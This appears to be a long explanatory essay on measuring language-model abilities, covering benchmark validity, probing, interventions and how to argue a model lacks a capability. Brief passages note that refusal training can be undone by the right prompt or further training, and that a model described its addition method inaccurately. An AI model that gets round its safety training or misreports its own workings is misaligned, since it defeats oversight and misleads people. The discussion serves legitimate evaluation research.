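| Claude Sonnet 5, high reasoning effort | 84% | 48% | 46% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 80% | 47% | 45% |
| LeRF-9B | 74% | 54% | 56% |

The camera questions serve as a control for the ability to read positions from a picture, though some of the gap may come from other differences in difficulty between the two sets of questions. Raising Claude Sonnet 5's reasoning effort from medium to high improved its score for viewpoints in the picture from 43% to 48%, but lowered its score for imagined observers from 49% to 46%.

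Xiao and colleagues found that models did substantially better when the picture contained arrows pointing forward, left and up from the person or object in question. They then trained Qwen3.5-9B to add such arrows itself, which produced LeRF-9B. When they turned its arrows by 90 degrees, its accuracy for imagined observers fell by about eight percentage points, so the model was evidently using them.

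Most of the overall improvement remained when the model was trained without the arrows. A version that went through the same training stages but never saw the arrows on the picture scored 57.2% overall, compared with 58.0% for the version that did and 52.8% for the original model. The training may have taught the model something new instead of revealing an ability it already had. An arrow pointing to someone's left also gives the model much of the information that a question about left and right is meant to make it work out, so the arrow removes the need for part of the ability being tested along with the task demand.

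## What counts as having an ability if a model works differently from people?

LeRF-9B works out what lies to someone else's left by drawing arrows on the scene, which people don't do. If a model gets right answers by a method no person uses, critics can dispute whether it has the ability or only imitates it. Some hold that understanding requires something like the human process. Others, including Millière and Rathkopf, ask whether the model's own process is general and reliable. Their test is better, but it works only if the tester specifies which cases the ability must cover and what help the model may have.

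### Why the process might matter

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described an imaginary machine that seems intelligent only because it looks up every reply in an enormous table. It could converse as well as a person, yet few people would say it understood anything. Beckmann and Queloz (2025), in *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, note that sceptics see language models as real-world approximations of this machine.

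Sceptics also argue from how ordinary tests work. A child who gets twenty varied sums right can probably do others, because children don't memorise thousands of sums. A language model can store far more, so the same twenty answers are weaker evidence that it can do others. Mancoridis and colleagues made a similar point about exams.

Beckmann and Queloz think that models have some kinds of understanding, but they give the sceptics further support. A language model usually runs many mechanisms at once, from recalling memorised text to applying general procedures, and a poor mechanism can override a good one. In one case, researchers found a mechanism that correctly followed the logical form of an argument, but it was outweighed by others that responded to the argument's content. The model was less likely to accept a valid argument that classed apples as "institutions" than a valid one that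 classed them as fruits. Its success with sensible arguments therefore didn't reliably predict how it would handle absurd ones.

People use shortcuts too, but Beckmann and Queloz argue that people can override them and look for a few principles that explain many facts. They say this is why we trust human understanding in unfamiliar cases.

### Adding numbers on a circle

Millière and Rathkopf agree that a lookup table is not competence. But they object to critics who treat any substantial difference from the human strategy as proof that a model's solution isn't general. They call this mechanistic chauvinism and sum it up in the slogan "all cognitive kinds are human cognitive kinds". They argue that a model that has learned a general procedure for addition can add, even if no person adds that way.

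The small network that Nanda and colleagues trained has such a procedure. Its numbers run from 0 to 112 and then start again, so 55 + 71 gives 13 instead of 126. As Beckmann and Queloz explain, the network treats each number as a turn around a circle. One step is 360/113 degrees, or about 3.19, so the sum works out like this:

55 steps + 71 steps = 175.2° + 226.2° = 401.4°

401.4° − 360° = 41.4° = 13 steps

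The network then scores every possible answer by the cosine of the angle between that answer and the total. The right answer scores 1, but its neighbour, 14, scores 0.998, which leaves almost no margin. The network therefore does the same sum on several circles that turn at different speeds and adds up the scores. The table shows how this would work with two circles, one turning 20 times as fast as the other.

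| Possible answer | Slow circle | Fast circle | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13 (correct) | 1.000 | 1.000 | 2.000 |
| 14 | 0.998 | 0.443 | 1.441 |
| 19 | 0.945 | 0.925 | 1.870 |
| 30 | 0.586 | 0.998 | 1.584 |

The slow circle barely separates 13 from 14, and the fast one barely separates 13 from 30, but together they favour 13. The actual network uses five speeds, which makes the right answer stand out more.

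People don't add this way, but the network's method also works for sums that were not in its training data. By contrast, a table that stores 30% of the 12,769 possible sums and guesses the rest is perfect on the stored sums but right less than 1% of the time on the others. The table and the network would score the same on a test that used only stored sums.

Millière and Rathkopf reject lookup tables because they can't handle new cases, but a table that stored all 12,769 sums would have no new cases to handle. In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, the philosophers Harding and Sharadin (2024) accept that memorising every case can give someone an ability. In their example, someone who had memorised every vase from the Ming dynasty would be able to detect forgeries. A sceptic may still deny that the full table understands addition, but then "understands" has to mean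 more than being able to give the right sum.

The network would also fail if the numbers started again after 113 instead of 112. Its circles have 113 steps, so it would get every sum that came to 113 or more wrong, which is about half of all sums. The full table would fail on the same sums. Whether a procedure is general therefore depends on the range of cases in question. *Evaluating AI Evaluation* (2024) recommends reporting an ability by the range of cases it covers, for example as the largest maze that a system can reliably solve. Unlike a percentage score, this figure does not change when a tester adds more easy mazes.

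### How larger models add

Full-sized language models also seem to add in ways that people don't. In *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025) gave three of them all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. They found that the models represent a number as a position on a kind of spiral, which combines a straight line with circles that repeat every 2, 5, 10 and 100 numbers. Removing the spiral from the internal state of one model, GPT-J, harmed its addition about as much as removing its whole representation of the number.

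Llama 3.1 8B got 98.0% of the sums right, GPT-J 80.5% and Pythia-6.9B 77.2%. A procedure can therefore apply to every sum in a range and still be unreliable. Nikankin and colleagues studied the same three models and concluded that they use a collection of rules of thumb instead of a single method. Even if that is right, a model could still be able to add, as long as its rules together gave the right answer across the range.

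Asking a model how it works does not settle such disputes, because its explanation may not match what it does. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One path through the model estimates the rough size of the answer while another works out its last digit. But when the researchers asked the model how it had reached 95, it described the standard school method of carrying the 1.

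One objection to Millière and Rathkopf is that human thought may seem the only proper standard for models, because people are the only undisputed example of thinking with language and models learn from text that people wrote. They reply that researchers can start from human abilities without having to find the same thing in models. If "adding" were defined as something that happens in a brain, no computer could add, and no experiment could show otherwise.

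### Comparing machines with idealised people

Critics can also hold models to a standard that people don't meet. Buckner (2021), in *Black Boxes or Unflattering Mirrors?*, calls this anthropofabulation, which means judging nonhuman performance against an inflated picture of human competence. It includes a mistake about how well people perform, in contrast to mechanistic chauvinism, which is a mistake about which processes count.

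One of Buckner's examples in *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligences* concerns the complaint that neural networks need far more examples than people do. An infant plays with a new toy for ten minutes, which people would ordinarily count as one example. But human vision takes in about 10 to 12 separate images per second, which makes 6,000 to 7,200 views of the toy, and the brain replays experiences during sleep. Buckner concludes that tens of thousands of examples would be a fairer count.

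By comparison, ImageNet, a standard collection for training image-recognition programs, has 14 million pictures in more than 20,000 categories, or fewer than 700 per category on average. However, the infant's views are all of the same toy, and a learner probably finds out more about cups from 700 pictures of different cups than from 7,000 views of one cup.

The best reply to Buckner is that people can sometimes learn from only one example. An adult who sees an unfamiliar handwritten character once can recognise it again and draw it stroke by stroke. Buckner answers that adults can do this only after long practice with other characters, which critics don't count. The computer models that critics offer as better imitations of human learning also contain a good deal of knowledge that programmers put in by hand.

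This answer works less well for the board game Go. The program AlphaGo played over 100 million games against itself, while its human opponent Lee Sedol could not have played more than 50,000 in his life. He would have had to replay each game 2,000 times in his head to match that. So people probably do learn Go from much less experience. But the amount of experience AlphaGo needed to learn Go does not show that it can't play.

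### What would a model do if it tried?

A sleeping pianist can still play the piano, because she would succeed if she tried. Harding and Sharadin adapt this old philosophical idea to AI. On their account, a model is capable of a task if, under some conditions, it would reliably succeed if it tried.

They count an output as an attempt at a task if aiming at that task is the best explanation of the output, without assuming that models have intentions. A tester can check this by changing the input. The output should change if the alteration matters to the task and stay the same if it doesn't. In their example, a model can answer "57" to 23 + 34 for very different reasons.

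| Prompt | If 23 becomes 24 | If "+" becomes "plus" | Is the model trying to add? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the question | 58 | 57 | Yes |
| An order to output 57 whatever the question, then the question | 57 | 57 | No |
| An order to output a random number from 50 to 60, then the question | Any number from 50 to 60 | Any number from 50 to 60 | No |

The tester sets aside any outputs that were not attempts and judges the model on the rest. If successes without trying don't count, then:

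chance of success = chance of trying × chance of success when trying

Suppose a model refuses to answer 60 of 100 sums, tries the other 40 and gets 38 right. It scores 38% overall but gets 95% of its attempts right. Harding and Sharadin would use the 95%, though they warn against relying on such a figure if the model tries only a narrow range of questions.

It can be hard to tell whether a model is attempting a task. Imagine a model whose answers to addition problems are always one too high. It responds to the numbers and ignores the wording, as it should if it is adding, but the rule "add the numbers, then add one" predicts its answers better. A tester could count every consistent mistake as a success at some other task, and then the model would never fail. Harding and Sharadin's procedure limits this risk by requiring the tester to choose the test for attempts in advance.

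*Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) describes a different account, on which a model can add if any circuit inside it can add, even if the circuit is inactive. At one stage, Nanda and colleagues' network had developed its general method, but its memorised answers still interfered. On the circuit account, the network could already add at that stage, whereas on Harding and Sharadin's account it could add only if some prompt or setting would have let it succeed. Deleting the memorised answers would not count, because it would produce a different model.

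Someone who wants to use the network needs Harding and Sharadin's account, because a method that never determines the network's answer doesn't help them. The circuit account is more useful for predicting which abilities a little more training might bring out.

Harding and Sharadin's account has trouble with a model trained so thoroughly not to produce hate speech that no prompt could make it try. It may still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet it seems natural to say that it has lost the ability. They suggest a possible amendment that would require the model to have some realistic chance of doing something that leads to success.

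### Whose ability is it?

Harding and Sharadin identify a model with its design and parameters, and treat prompts, tools and the software that picks each token as conditions of the test. This distinction is a starting point for thinking about cases where a model fails at first and then succeeds with help.

| Help given | Who has the ability? |
|---|---|
| Examples in the prompt | The bare model, unless the examples taught it the rule |
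| Room to write out its steps | The bare model, when it may write |
| Further training | The retrained model, and perhaps the original |
| Code or other tools | The bare model for the steps it does itself, and the model with its tools for the whole task |

Adding a few solved problems to the prompt doesn't change a model's parameters. Harding and Sharadin think these examples help partly by getting the model to try the intended task instead of another one. This is plausible for addition, which a model will have seen many times in training. It is less plausible for a rule the tester has just invented. Success then shows that the model can learn the rule from examples, not that it already knew it. If the prompt contains the answer, success shows only that the model can copy.

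A model is more likely to succeed at a task if it can write out the steps in a scratchpad first. It produces those steps with the same parameters it uses to answer, so the ability belongs to the model. But a model that needs to write 200 words first can't answer immediately, and a tester who cares about speed should count answering immediately as a separate ability. If the tester supplies the steps, the model has shown only that it can follow them.

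Harding and Sharadin count a model that has been trained further as a new model, because training changes the parameters. They add that if a model needs very little further training to show an ability, the original model probably had that ability already. For instance, a model that can solve thousands of varied sums after training on twenty of them can hardly have learned addition from those twenty.

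The type of training alone does not settle whether a model has gained a new ability or is showing one it already had. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) points out that training on good demonstrations can give a model behaviour it would never have produced on its own. If training by reward keeps the model close to its starting point, it may only make existing behaviour more frequent. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) offers formal definitions for distinguishing the two cases.

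*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) separates tasks on which success is practically impossible from those on which it is reliable, and leaves a middle region. Suppose training raises a model's success rate from 1 in 50 to 9 in 10. The original model could reach the answer, but not reliably. Its rare successes are evidence of ability only if they are more frequent than lucky guesses. A model that guesses three-digit numbers at random will be right, on average, once in 900 tries.

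Training can also hide an ability. Training a model to refuse harmful requests mainly makes it less likely to try to fulfill them, and Harding and Sharadin note that the right prompt or a little more training can undo the effect. If a perfect filter instead blocked harmful replies after the model wrote them, the model would keep the ability, but the model and filter together would lack it.

If a model turns a word problem into a line of code and a computer runs it, the model has shown that it can set up the problem, but the computer did the arithmetic. Whether this counts as a pass depends on the purpose of the test. Millière and Rathkopf regard counting as a side issue in letter-string analogies, so on their view GPT-4's success with code is evidence that it can reason by analogy. In a test of counting, the same code would do the task being tested. One check is to give the same tool to a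 much weaker model. If that model also passes, the tool probably accounts for most of the success.

Harding and Sharadin suggest treating anything that stays the same in every test as part of the model. If a company always supplies its model with a code interpreter, it makes sense to evaluate the two together. They also think elaborate software that chains together many model calls is best treated as a new model.

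### Can a defender explain away every failure?

Harding and Sharadin's account can be criticized for making claims about hidden abilities unfalsifiable. If a model has an ability whenever some set of conditions would let it succeed, a defender can always say that the right prompt hasn't been found, because nobody can try every prompt. Auxiliary oversight is the mistake of assuming that every failure shows a missing ability, but it is no better to assume that no failure does.

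As in the disputes about children, a defender has to name a demand and predict what will happen when a tester removes it. According to Millière and Rathkopf, the demand must make performance worse and be conceptually independent of the ability being tested. For example, a need to count can excuse failure on a test of analogy, but not on a test of counting.

Suppose a model solves 40% of a set of addition word problems, and someone defends it by saying that it can add but misreads the stories. If that is right, the model should do much better on the bare sums, and it should often pick the wrong numbers out of the stories. If it picks the right numbers 98% of the time and solves only 45% of the bare sums, misreading doesn't explain its low score.

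Several small excuses may not be enough either. The defender might name three demands, each of which the model copes with 95% of the time in separate tests. If the three problems arise independently, a model that could add perfectly should still score about 86% (0.95³ ≈ 0.86), so these demands can't explain a score of 40%.

She could name a fourth demand without contradicting herself, but each failed prediction makes the next excuse less believable. She and the tester can also agree beforehand on which prompts, tools and amounts of reasoning are fair, which limits the conditions under which the claim is tested.

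When a model is said to fail despite having an ability, researchers can sometimes check the explanation by looking inside the model. Nanda and colleagues tested whether memorised answers were interfering with their network's general method. They switched off everything except the components that carried out the method and measured how well those components did alone at different points in training.

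Critics who dismiss a model's success because its method isn't human should meet the same standard by naming cases in which that method will fail. They could list thousands for the table that stores 30% of the sums, but they would struggle to find many among the numbers from 0 to 112 for the network that adds on circles.

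## What evidence shows that a model has an ability?

A model's success is good evidence of an ability only if the model would probably have failed without that ability. Many well-known tests of language models don't meet this standard, because a shortcut, a familiar question or a convenient format can also let a model pass. The evidence is stronger when several kinds of test rule out these other explanations. Researchers can also look inside a model, but finding relevant information there doesn't show that the model uses it.

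### How much does one pass tell us?

Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it. A model with the ability passes 90% of the items on her test, and a model without it passes 70%, because a shortcut works on most of them. After the model passes one item, the probability that it has the ability is:

0.9 / (0.9 + 0.7) = 0.56

The pass has raised the probability only from 50% to 56%. Now suppose she matches each item with a control item and counts a pass only if the model gets both right. A model with the ability does this 81% of the time (0.9 × 0.9), but a model that relies on the shortcut does it only 10% of the time. After one passed pair, the probability is:

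0.81 / (0.81 + 0.10) = 0.89

More items of the original kind are a poor substitute for controls. The model would have to pass nine of them in a row to give as much evidence as one passed pair. Even that assumes a model without the ability would pass each item by luck, independently of the others. A shortcut that works on one item usually works on similar ones, so the later passes may add almost no evidence.

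### Five criteria for a positive claim

Control items address only one of the ways a pass can mislead. The table lists five criteria for claiming that a model has an ability, along with a result that would violate each one.

| Criterion | Reason | Result that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| The tester defines the ability before testing | Otherwise she can fit the definition to whatever the model did | She tests sums below 100, then claims that the model can do arithmetic |
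| Control items defeat the likely shortcuts | A shortcut can produce the same right answers | The model says that two rows are still equal after someone adds a coin, as many did on ConservationBench |
| Success carries over to new content and formats | The ability should not depend on particular words or a particular layout | The model can put animals in order of size, but not invented objects |
| The items are new to the model | It may have memorised the answers | Its score drops on newly written items of equal difficulty |
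| Different measures agree | Any single test has its own flaws | The model picks the right diagnosis from a list but misses it in a patient's records |

A model that fails one criterion for an ability may still have a narrower version of that ability. For example, a model that can order animals by size but not invented objects may still be able to compare the sizes of familiar things.

### How well do current tests meet these criteria?

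A benchmark is a standard set of test items with a method of scoring them. For *Measuring what Matters*, 29 experts reviewed 445 articles that introduced benchmarks for language models at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. The researchers started with 46,114 articles and narrowed them down with a keyword search, screening by GPT-4o mini and a final selection by the experts.

| What the article did | Share of articles |
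|---|---|
| Defined what the benchmark measures | 78% |
| Gave evidence that the benchmark measures it | 53% |
| Compared the benchmark with others like it | 35% |
| Compared models with people | 32% |
| Used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty | 16% |

Even the higher figures offer limited reassurance. Almost half of the definitions were of contested ideas, such as "harmlessness". The evidence that a benchmark measured the right thing could be as weak as a suggestion that its design captured users' intentions better. The percentages are also approximate, because experts who read the same article often disagreed. Their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

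About 12% of the benchmarks used only data that was easy to obtain, and another 27% used some such data. Relying on it can limit what a high score shows. For example, if a benchmark reuses questions from a mathematics exam that bans calculators, the numbers will be easy to work with, so a high score won't predict how well a model handles harder numbers.

The review examines GSM8K, a popular benchmark of grade-school mathematics word problems. Its creators explained what they were testing and wrote new problems for it. But a model also has to read the story and do the arithmetic, and the reviewers recommend measuring these skills separately. For example, a tester could accept a correct expression such as 8 × 5 × 5 and let a computer calculate the total. Models also did significantly worse on new problems of the same kind, probably because GSM8K's problems had leaked into their training data.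 The reviewers concluded that GSM8K is a generally valid test of grade-school mathematics problems, but that claims about "logical reasoning" need more support.

Newly written problems can still be familiar to a model, which may have seen thousands like them. Tasks in an invented language are less likely to be familiar. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) reports that models that had done well on established benchmarks found such tasks difficult, and suggests that some of those benchmarks don't require the abilities they are supposed to measure. That is plausible, although the tasks also require a model to learn an unfamiliar language from a prompt.

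### Borrowing controls from animal research

Psychologists who study animals can't ask their subjects to explain an answer, so they have had to develop careful controls. Rane, Kirkman and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, recommend that testers of language models adopt five of their habits:

- Look hard for other explanations of a success, and design controls for them.
- Vary the test materials.
- Study the kinds of mistake as well as the score.
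- Keep claims about behaviour separate from claims about what produces it.
- Adapt the test to the subject, so that it has a fair chance to succeed.

In one early experiment, chimpanzees saw a picture and then had to choose the matching one from several. They were right more than 90% of the time, but control tests showed that they had learned 17 separate rules about which picture to choose in which situation, rather than the general rule "choose the one that matches". Pigeons on a similar task memorised the answers when there were 24 pictures, but learned the general rule when there were up to 768.

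Ruling out every shortcut can take several controls. Brannon and Terrace tested whether monkeys could judge the number of shapes in a picture. More shapes usually cover more area, so a monkey could judge by area. Keeping the total area the same makes the shapes smaller when there are more of them, so a monkey could judge by size instead. The researchers used seven sets of pictures to rule out such alternatives.

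Rane and colleagues applied these ideas to transitive inference, the ability to conclude that A is bigger than C because A is bigger than B and B is bigger than C. In *Position*, they tested GPT-4o on increasingly abstract versions of this task.

| Task | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Compare A and C in a three-item problem | 100% |
| Compare animals described in their true order of size | 97% |
| Compare random strings of characters | 92% |
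| Compare animals described in the reverse of their true order | 78% |
| Compare words after learning their order from feedback | 40% |

In the last task, the model saw two words at a time and learned from feedback which one was correct. The seven words had a hidden order, so A was correct against B, B against C, and so on. GPT-4o learned each of these neighbouring pairs within three to five attempts. But when it had to choose between words it had not seen together, such as B and F, it did no better than guessing.

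Rane and colleagues concluded that GPT-4o lacked a general ability to make transitive inferences. GPT-4o did fail the criterion that success should carry over to new formats. But the last task also required the model to detect that the words formed an order, whereas the other versions stated this. The scores therefore support a narrower positive claim that GPT-4o could usually draw the inference when the prompt stated the comparisons. The 92% for random strings is especially good evidence because the model could not have used information about animals.

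### Do different tests agree?

Two tests of the same ability should rank models in a similar order, and their rankings should match each other more closely than either matches the rankings from tests of other abilities. Desai, Truong and colleagues checked this in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) by running 53 models on 56 benchmarks. They dropped eight benchmarks that had scoring problems or barely separated the models, and compared the rankings on the other 48.

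Scores on reasoning tests correlated with scores on knowledge tests about as strongly as with scores on other reasoning tests, so a high score on a "reasoning" benchmark is weak evidence of reasoning in particular. Benchmarks with the same safety label, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models quite differently, though a label like "bias" may cover several distinct problems, and a model can have one without the others.

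A shared format can make two tests agree for the wrong reason. Desai and colleagues compared benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal that used multiple choice, exact matching of a written answer, or another model as the judge. A shared format predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared subject did, with coefficients of 0.275 and 0.138. A tester who wants independent evidence should choose tests with different formats.

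Some benchmarks also seem to measure something other than what their labels suggest. In one question from BBQ, a test of bias, John and Maria often go to the gym together, and the model must say who is strong. The right answer is that nobody can tell. A biased model may choose John, but so may a model that reasons poorly. Accuracy on BBQ agreed more closely with results on reasoning benchmarks than with results on other bias benchmarks.

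Desai and colleagues acknowledge that these comparisons are limited because more advanced models tend to do better on nearly everything. Two tests can therefore rank models alike even if they measure different abilities. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites work by Kearns, who found that simple statistical summaries of benchmark scores tend to reflect a model's size instead of any specific ability. Comparing models of similar overall strength would better distinguish reasoning from knowledge.

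*Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) describes a stricter approach from the philosophy of psychology. Researchers first state how the ability should relate to other abilities, then check whether test scores follow that pattern. It is often most useful to compare scores with success in the task people care about. *Gold vs. Translation* (2026) describes a study in which high scores on medical exam benchmarks did not predict models' performance with real clinical records.

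### Which abilities does a benchmark draw on?

Another way to find out what a benchmark measures is to damage a model and see which scores fall. Kim, Shim and colleagues (2025) did this in *Benchmark Profiling* for ten abilities, such as deductive reasoning, and ten well-known benchmarks. They had a model write 2,000 multiple-choice questions for each ability. Human experts given a sample matched the questions to the intended ability 92% of the time.

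The researchers then estimated which of a model's parameters mattered most for each set of questions. They set about 1% of the parameters in one type of component to zero and ran the benchmarks again. They measured the effect as follows:

impact = (original score − score after damage) / (original score − score from guessing)

For example, if a model's score on a four-option test falls from 65% to 61%, the impact is 0.04 / 0.40, or 0.1, which means the model has lost a tenth of its advantage over guessing.

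Damaging parameters linked to quantitative reasoning in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct had an impact of 0.06 on GSM8K. The impact was larger, at 0.09, for parameters linked to knowledge of facts and for those linked to relationships between people or things. On LogiQA, a test of logical reasoning, the impact was 0.02 for deduction and 0.03 for reasoning about time. Kim and colleagues concluded that most benchmarks draw on a mix of abilities, which labels such as "maths" and "logic" describe poorly.

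The general conclusion is believable, but the details are uncertain. Impacts were below 0.1 on all but the two programming benchmarks, so the rankings depend on small differences. Kim and colleagues checked their questions and their choice of components, but neither check shows what happens when the same number of randomly chosen parameters are set to zero. Without that control, some of the loss may come from general damage to the model. The reported values are also inconsistent. For quantitative reasoning, the paper elsewhere gives a fall on GSM8K from 77.3% to 74.2%, which is an impact of 0.04 by its own formula, not the reported 0.06.

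### Reading information from inside a model

As a language model processes text, each of its layers turns one set of numbers into another. A probe is a small, separate program that researchers train to predict a property of the text from these numbers. If it succeeds, the numbers contain information about that property. *What do your logits know?* (2026) lists studies in which probes recovered the grammatical structure of sentences, facts about the world, and the right answer when the model had written a wrong one.

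He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, compared probes with Hu and Levy's two methods, prompting and reading a model's probabilities. They tested six models with 7 or 8 billion parameters on pairs such as "Mice are hurting a waiter" and "Mice was hurting a waiter". On syntax, prompting gave an average score of 56.1%, little better than guessing. The probes scored 97%, and reading the probabilities gave a score in between. Training the models to follow instructions improved their answers to prompts about grammar but barely changed the probe results.

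He et al. propose treating the probe's result as the "ground truth" about a model's competence. This goes too far, partly because researchers train a probe on labelled examples, and it may learn to spot ungrammatical sentences from a cue that has little to do with the model's knowledge of grammar. To control for this, He et al. also trained probes on random numbers assigned to each sentence, and lowered the score if those probes did well.

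But random numbers contain no information about the words, so this control can't reveal a cue in the words. One of the English tests, on ellipsis (the omission of words that a reader can supply), seems to have had such a cue. The probe could already do this test using only the numbers for the last word, before the model had combined that word with the rest of the sentence, so success on it is no evidence that the model understands ellipsis.

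### Information that a model doesn't use

A probe can also find information that does not affect the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the inner workings of models, gives the example of information left over from earlier processing. To find out whether a model uses the information, researchers have to change it and see whether the answer changes.

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a network that counted black shapes in an image without error. The network divides an image into a grid of patches and gathers information from them into a summary, which it uses to answer. The researchers took one image with two shapes and another with only one of those shapes. They copied the network's internal numbers at one position in one layer from one image to the other to see whether the count would change.

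| Place in the network | Can a probe read the count? | Does copying the numbers change the answer? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch with a shape, middle layers | Poorly | Yes |
| Patch with a shape, final layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary, middle layers | Yes, over 90% accuracy | No |
| Summary, final layers | Yes | Yes |

The network used information about the count, but not everywhere the probe could find it, so a researcher with only a probe would have looked for the counting process in the wrong places. Language models show a similar mismatch. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports that switching off features used by both a probe and the model changed the model's output much more often than switching off the same number of features used only by the probe.

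This weakens He and colleagues' conclusion. Their probes show that the models contained information about grammar, but not that the models could use it to judge a sentence. The results were also fairly good when the researchers read the models' probabilities. That is better evidence of use, because a model chooses its words according to those probabilities.

### What does changing a model's internal state add?

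Two networks can give the same answers for different reasons. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (2026) demonstrates this with a small task involving pictures of digits. Any explanation a researcher infers from the answers alone will wrongly predict how some network with the same answers responds to at least 36% of internal changes, even if the researcher collects more answers of the same kind.

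In *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025) made changes inside Llama-3-70B-Instruct to study how it answers questions about beliefs. In a simplified version of one story, Bob fills a container with beer, and then Carla fills another with coffee. When asked what Carla believes her container holds, the model answers "coffee".

The researchers suspected that the model does this in two steps. It first identifies the answer as the second drink in the story, then retrieves that drink's name from earlier in the text. To test this, they wrote another story with the characters in the opposite order and different drinks, where the right answer was "tea", the first drink mentioned. They then copied the model's internal numbers from the end of the tea prompt to the end of the coffee prompt.

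If the copied numbers stood for the word "tea", the model should now answer "tea". If they stood only for "the first drink", it should answer "beer", which is wrong for both stories. When the researchers copied numbers from layers 34 to 52, the model answered "beer". When they copied numbers from layers after 56, it answered "tea" in all 80 cases, apparently because it had looked up the word by then.

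The answer "beer" is strong evidence because the two-step explanation predicted it and a simple association between Carla and coffee would not have. The same procedure should work with names and drinks the model has never seen together. But the researchers studied only stories the model had answered correctly, and most of those stories followed a rigid pattern. The result does not show that the model can work out what someone would see through a transparent container.

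Davies, Jiang and Zhai (2023), in *Competence-Based Analysis of Language Models*, turn this kind of experiment into a definition of competence. The correct verb in "the chickens cross the road" depends on whether the subject is singular or plural. Changing the model's internal representation of that property should therefore change the verb it produces, while changing its representation of an irrelevant property should not. A model's competence is how closely its outputs match this pattern, averaged over many such changes. This measure can detect a model that gets the right verb for the wrong reason, but it requires changing one property without disturbing others, which is difficult.

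A researcher also risks finding whatever procedure she is looking for. To say that a network follows a procedure, she has to match the network's internal numbers to the procedure's steps. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a proof by Sutter and colleagues, from *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), that a complicated enough match can make a network fit any suitable procedure. Prakash and colleagues' result is less open to this objection. The model also answered "beer" when they copied all of its internal numbers at that point, so the effect did not depend on a complicated match.

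## What evidence shows that a model lacks an ability?

A failed test is good evidence that a model lacks an ability only if a model with the ability would probably have passed. Testers can rarely be sure of this, because a model can fail for many reasons and nobody can try every prompt and tool. They can still make a strong case by ruling out the other likely causes of failure and saying exactly what they tried. Developers need such a case if they want to release a model on the grounds that it can't do something dangerous.

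### Why absence is harder to show

If a model passes a test that rules out luck and shortcuts, it can do the task under at least one set of conditions. To show that a model can't do a task, a tester has to argue that it would also fail under conditions she hasn't tried. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review of research on general-purpose AI, notes that performance depends heavily on the prompt and the test items. This makes it difficult to show with high confidence that a system cannot do a dangerous task.

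Suppose a tester thinks a model is equally likely to have an ability or lack it. Her test has an awkward format, so a model with the ability fails 40% of the time. A model without it fails 95% of the time and otherwise passes by luck. After one failure, the probability that the model has the ability is:

0.40 / (0.40 + 0.95) = 0.30

The failure has lowered the probability only from 50% to 30%. Now suppose she removes most of the distracting demands, so that a model with the ability fails only 5% of the time. After a failure on the new test, the probability is:

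0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95) = 0.05

The answer also depends on what she believed beforehand. If a slightly weaker model already has the ability, she might start with an 80% probability that this model has it too. One failure would then lower that probability to 63% on the awkward test or 17% on the better one.

Repeating the awkward test may not help much, because a model that misreads the instructions once will probably misread them again.

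### Criteria for a claim of absence

The table lists five criteria for claiming that a model lacks an ability and applies them to a test in which a model must find security holes in computer programs.

| Criterion | What the tester might do |
|---|---|
| Name the demands that the test imposes | She notes that the model must read a long program, use a command line, write a report in a set format and be willing to help |
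| Remove the demands one at a time | She shortens the program, then accepts a report in any format, and so on |
| Show that the model meets the demands on a matched task | She asks it to find a misspelt word in the same program, with the same tools and report format |
| Make a serious effort at elicitation | She tries other prompts, better tools, more time and further training |
| Limit the claim to the conditions tried | She writes that the model found none of 40 holes with these tools and this budget, not that it can't find security holes |

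Removing demands one at a time shows which ones matter, but it can miss two demands that each block success on their own. If the model refuses to help and its command line is also broken, fixing either problem alone will change nothing. The tester should also try removing all the demands together.

The tester can use the matched task to estimate how often an able model would fail. If the model finds the misspelt word 95% of the time, the demands that the two tasks share should make an able model fail only about 5% of the time, as in the second calculation above. But the tasks may not share every demand. A model that refuses to look for security holes may still look for spelling mistakes, so the tester has to check for refusals separately.

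Millière and Rathkopf mention a similar problem with the mirror test for animals. Researchers mark an animal's body where it can see the mark only in a mirror, and treat an attempt to remove the mark as a sign that the animal recognises itself. An animal that recognises itself may still fail because it doesn't care about the mark. A matched task would put the mark where the animal can see it directly. If the animal ignores that mark too, its failure with the mirror is weak evidence that it doesn't recognise itself.

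Many published claims don't meet the last criterion. *Frontier Lag* (2026) argues that a claim about a model's capabilities is really a claim about a testing configuration unless it includes how the testers elicited them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends that evaluation reports record the system version, environment, task, elicitation procedure and success criteria, as well as the assumptions that connect the model's behaviour on the test to a real risk.

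### What a hundred failures rule out

A tester who sees no successes can still calculate how high the success rate might be. If a model succeeds with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, the chance that it fails all 100 is (1 − p)¹⁰⁰. To find the highest rate that 100 failures leave plausible, she sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰ = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/100) ≈ 0.03

She can therefore say with 95% confidence that the success rate is below about 3%. For larger numbers of trials, this limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of trials, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 failures in a row.

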